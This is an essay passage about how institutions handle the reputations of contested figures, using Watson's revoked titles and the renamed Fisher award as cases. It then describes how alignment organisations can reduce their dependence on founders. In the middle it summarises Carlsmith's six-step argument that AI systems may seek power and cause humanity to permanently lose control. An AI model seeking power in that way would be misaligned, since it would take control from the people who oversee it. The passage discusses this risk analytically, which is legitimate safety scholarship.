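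At that stage, the laboratory still praised Watson's scientific legacy. Scientific American's *James Watson retires, gives statement, has media ties questioned* quotes one of his co-authors, who thought a media company should obviously drop him as an adviser because he was "damaged goods". That reason concerns the company's image, and it would have been more useful to ask whether he gave good advice.

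Watson then said in a documentary broadcast in January 2019 that his views had not changed, according to Associated Press' *Lab revokes honors for controversial DNA scientist Watson*. The laboratory revoked his remaining titles of chancellor emeritus, professor emeritus and honorary trustee. Huntington Now's *Cold Spring Harbor Lab Revokes Watson’s Honorary Titles* quotes its statement, which called his remarks "reprehensible, unsupported by science". The laboratory added that he had in effect reversed his apology.

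The titles rewarded decades of service, which nothing in the documentary could undo, and Watson was 90 and no longer ran anything. These facts would be a strong objection to taking away a prize for a discovery. But an emeritus title also presents its holder as part of the institution, and a genetics laboratory has a particular interest in not seeming to share Watson's views on genetics and race. The laboratory had let him keep the titles for eleven years after his first remarks, so it was reacting mainly to his withdrawn apology.

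### The Fisher lecture

Ronald Fisher died in 1962, so the dispute was over the name of an award. COPSS (2020), a committee of the presidents of statistical societies, retired its R. A. Fisher Award and Lecture to create "a more just, equitable, diverse, and inclusive statistical community". It acknowledged his fundamental contributions to statistics and planned a conference session on his role in eugenics. The announcement did not mention his mistake about smoking. Kathryn Roeder, whom the committee had already chosen for 2020, received the award under a new name, the *Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship*.

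Critics objected that the charges against Fisher were unfounded and that COPSS had acted within weeks of an online petition, without wide discussion among statisticians. COPSS said it had heard the calls for more deliberation and accepted that not everybody would agree. The complaint about procedure seems stronger, because COPSS renamed the award before it promised to set up a group to write guidelines for naming awards, so nobody could check the decision against a rule.

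There was still a reasonable case for the change. Every winner of such an award is associated with its namesake, and some may not want that namesake to be a eugenicist. Statisticians can use Fisher's methods whatever they call the lecture, so the change didn't hinder their work. A society can avoid some of these disputes by recording, when it creates an honour, what the honour is for and what would justify changing it.

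### What an alignment organisation can do

Alignment organisations took many of their assumptions from a few people, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They can reduce this dependence without judging either man.

The first measure is to restate the founding arguments without their authors' names. The best-known restatement of the case for AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It carries Carlsmith's own name but doesn't ask readers to trust any founder. Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

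1. By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan, act on goals and understand their situation well enough to gain power (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent).
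5. This ends with humanity permanently losing power (40 per cent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader who thinks the third step is only half as likely can halve its probability and get about 2.6 per cent. A bare statement that doom is nearly certain gives readers no steps to adjust. But the format shares the weakness Harms saw in estimates with many stages.

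A restatement can fail because readers recognise the founder's ideas or vocabulary, or because the person restating the argument fixes its flaws without saying so. The organisation can check for recognition by asking reviewers to guess the author, and for unacknowledged fixes by having someone who did not write the restatement compare its premises with those of the original. It could also show the founder's name to only half its reviewers and compare the two groups, but this would take many reviewers. With ten in each group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Smith's name and no name about one time in four.

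The second measure is to pay sceptics to review the argument. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their reviews. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. The reviews showed which steps people disagreed about, but did not settle the question.

This measure fails if the organisation picks sceptics who are friendly to it or too busy to review carefully, or if it ignores what they write. To reduce these risks, the organisation could let a prominent critic choose some reviewers, and could say beforehand which objections would change its plans. If ten reviews in a row change nothing, the organisation is probably commissioning them only for appearances.

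The third measure is to look for independent support. Carlsmith's report is only partly independent, because he drew on earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Open Philanthropy funds AI safety research. The International AI Safety Report is less tied to any one founder. More than a hundred experts contribute to it, and more than thirty countries nominate members of its advisory panel. Its second edition, from February 2026, noted that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones. That gives some support for taking the risk seriously, but none for the claim that extinction is nearly certain. The judgement is also ten months old, and AI changes quickly.

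Sources can also appear more independent than they are. For example, Bengio, who chairs the international report, has long been close to Hinton. An organisation can test for this by tracing each premise to the experiment or argument it came from. If five reports all trace back to the same essay, they should count as one source.

The last measure is to keep a list of beliefs that still rest on one person's word. A few entries might look like this.

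| Belief | Whose word it rests on | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers can't simply write a goal into a neural network** | Nobody's, since other researchers can check it | Nothing needed |
| **The chance of extinction from AI within thirty years is 10 to 20 per cent** | Hinton's | Estimates for each step, from people with different starting views |
| **Technical research is a better use of new staff than campaigning for a halt** | For some people, the young Yudkowsky's | A comparison of what each has achieved |

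The third entry shows why the list needs dates. Yudkowsky now wants to halt AI research, so someone who took up technical work on his advice may be relying on a judgement he has since abandoned.

Such a list is easy to neglect, and people may write "widely accepted" beside something they all heard from the same person. A manager can check by picking a few beliefs at random and asking several colleagues, separately, for the best evidence for each. If they all name the same person and nobody can explain the argument, that belief should be on the list.
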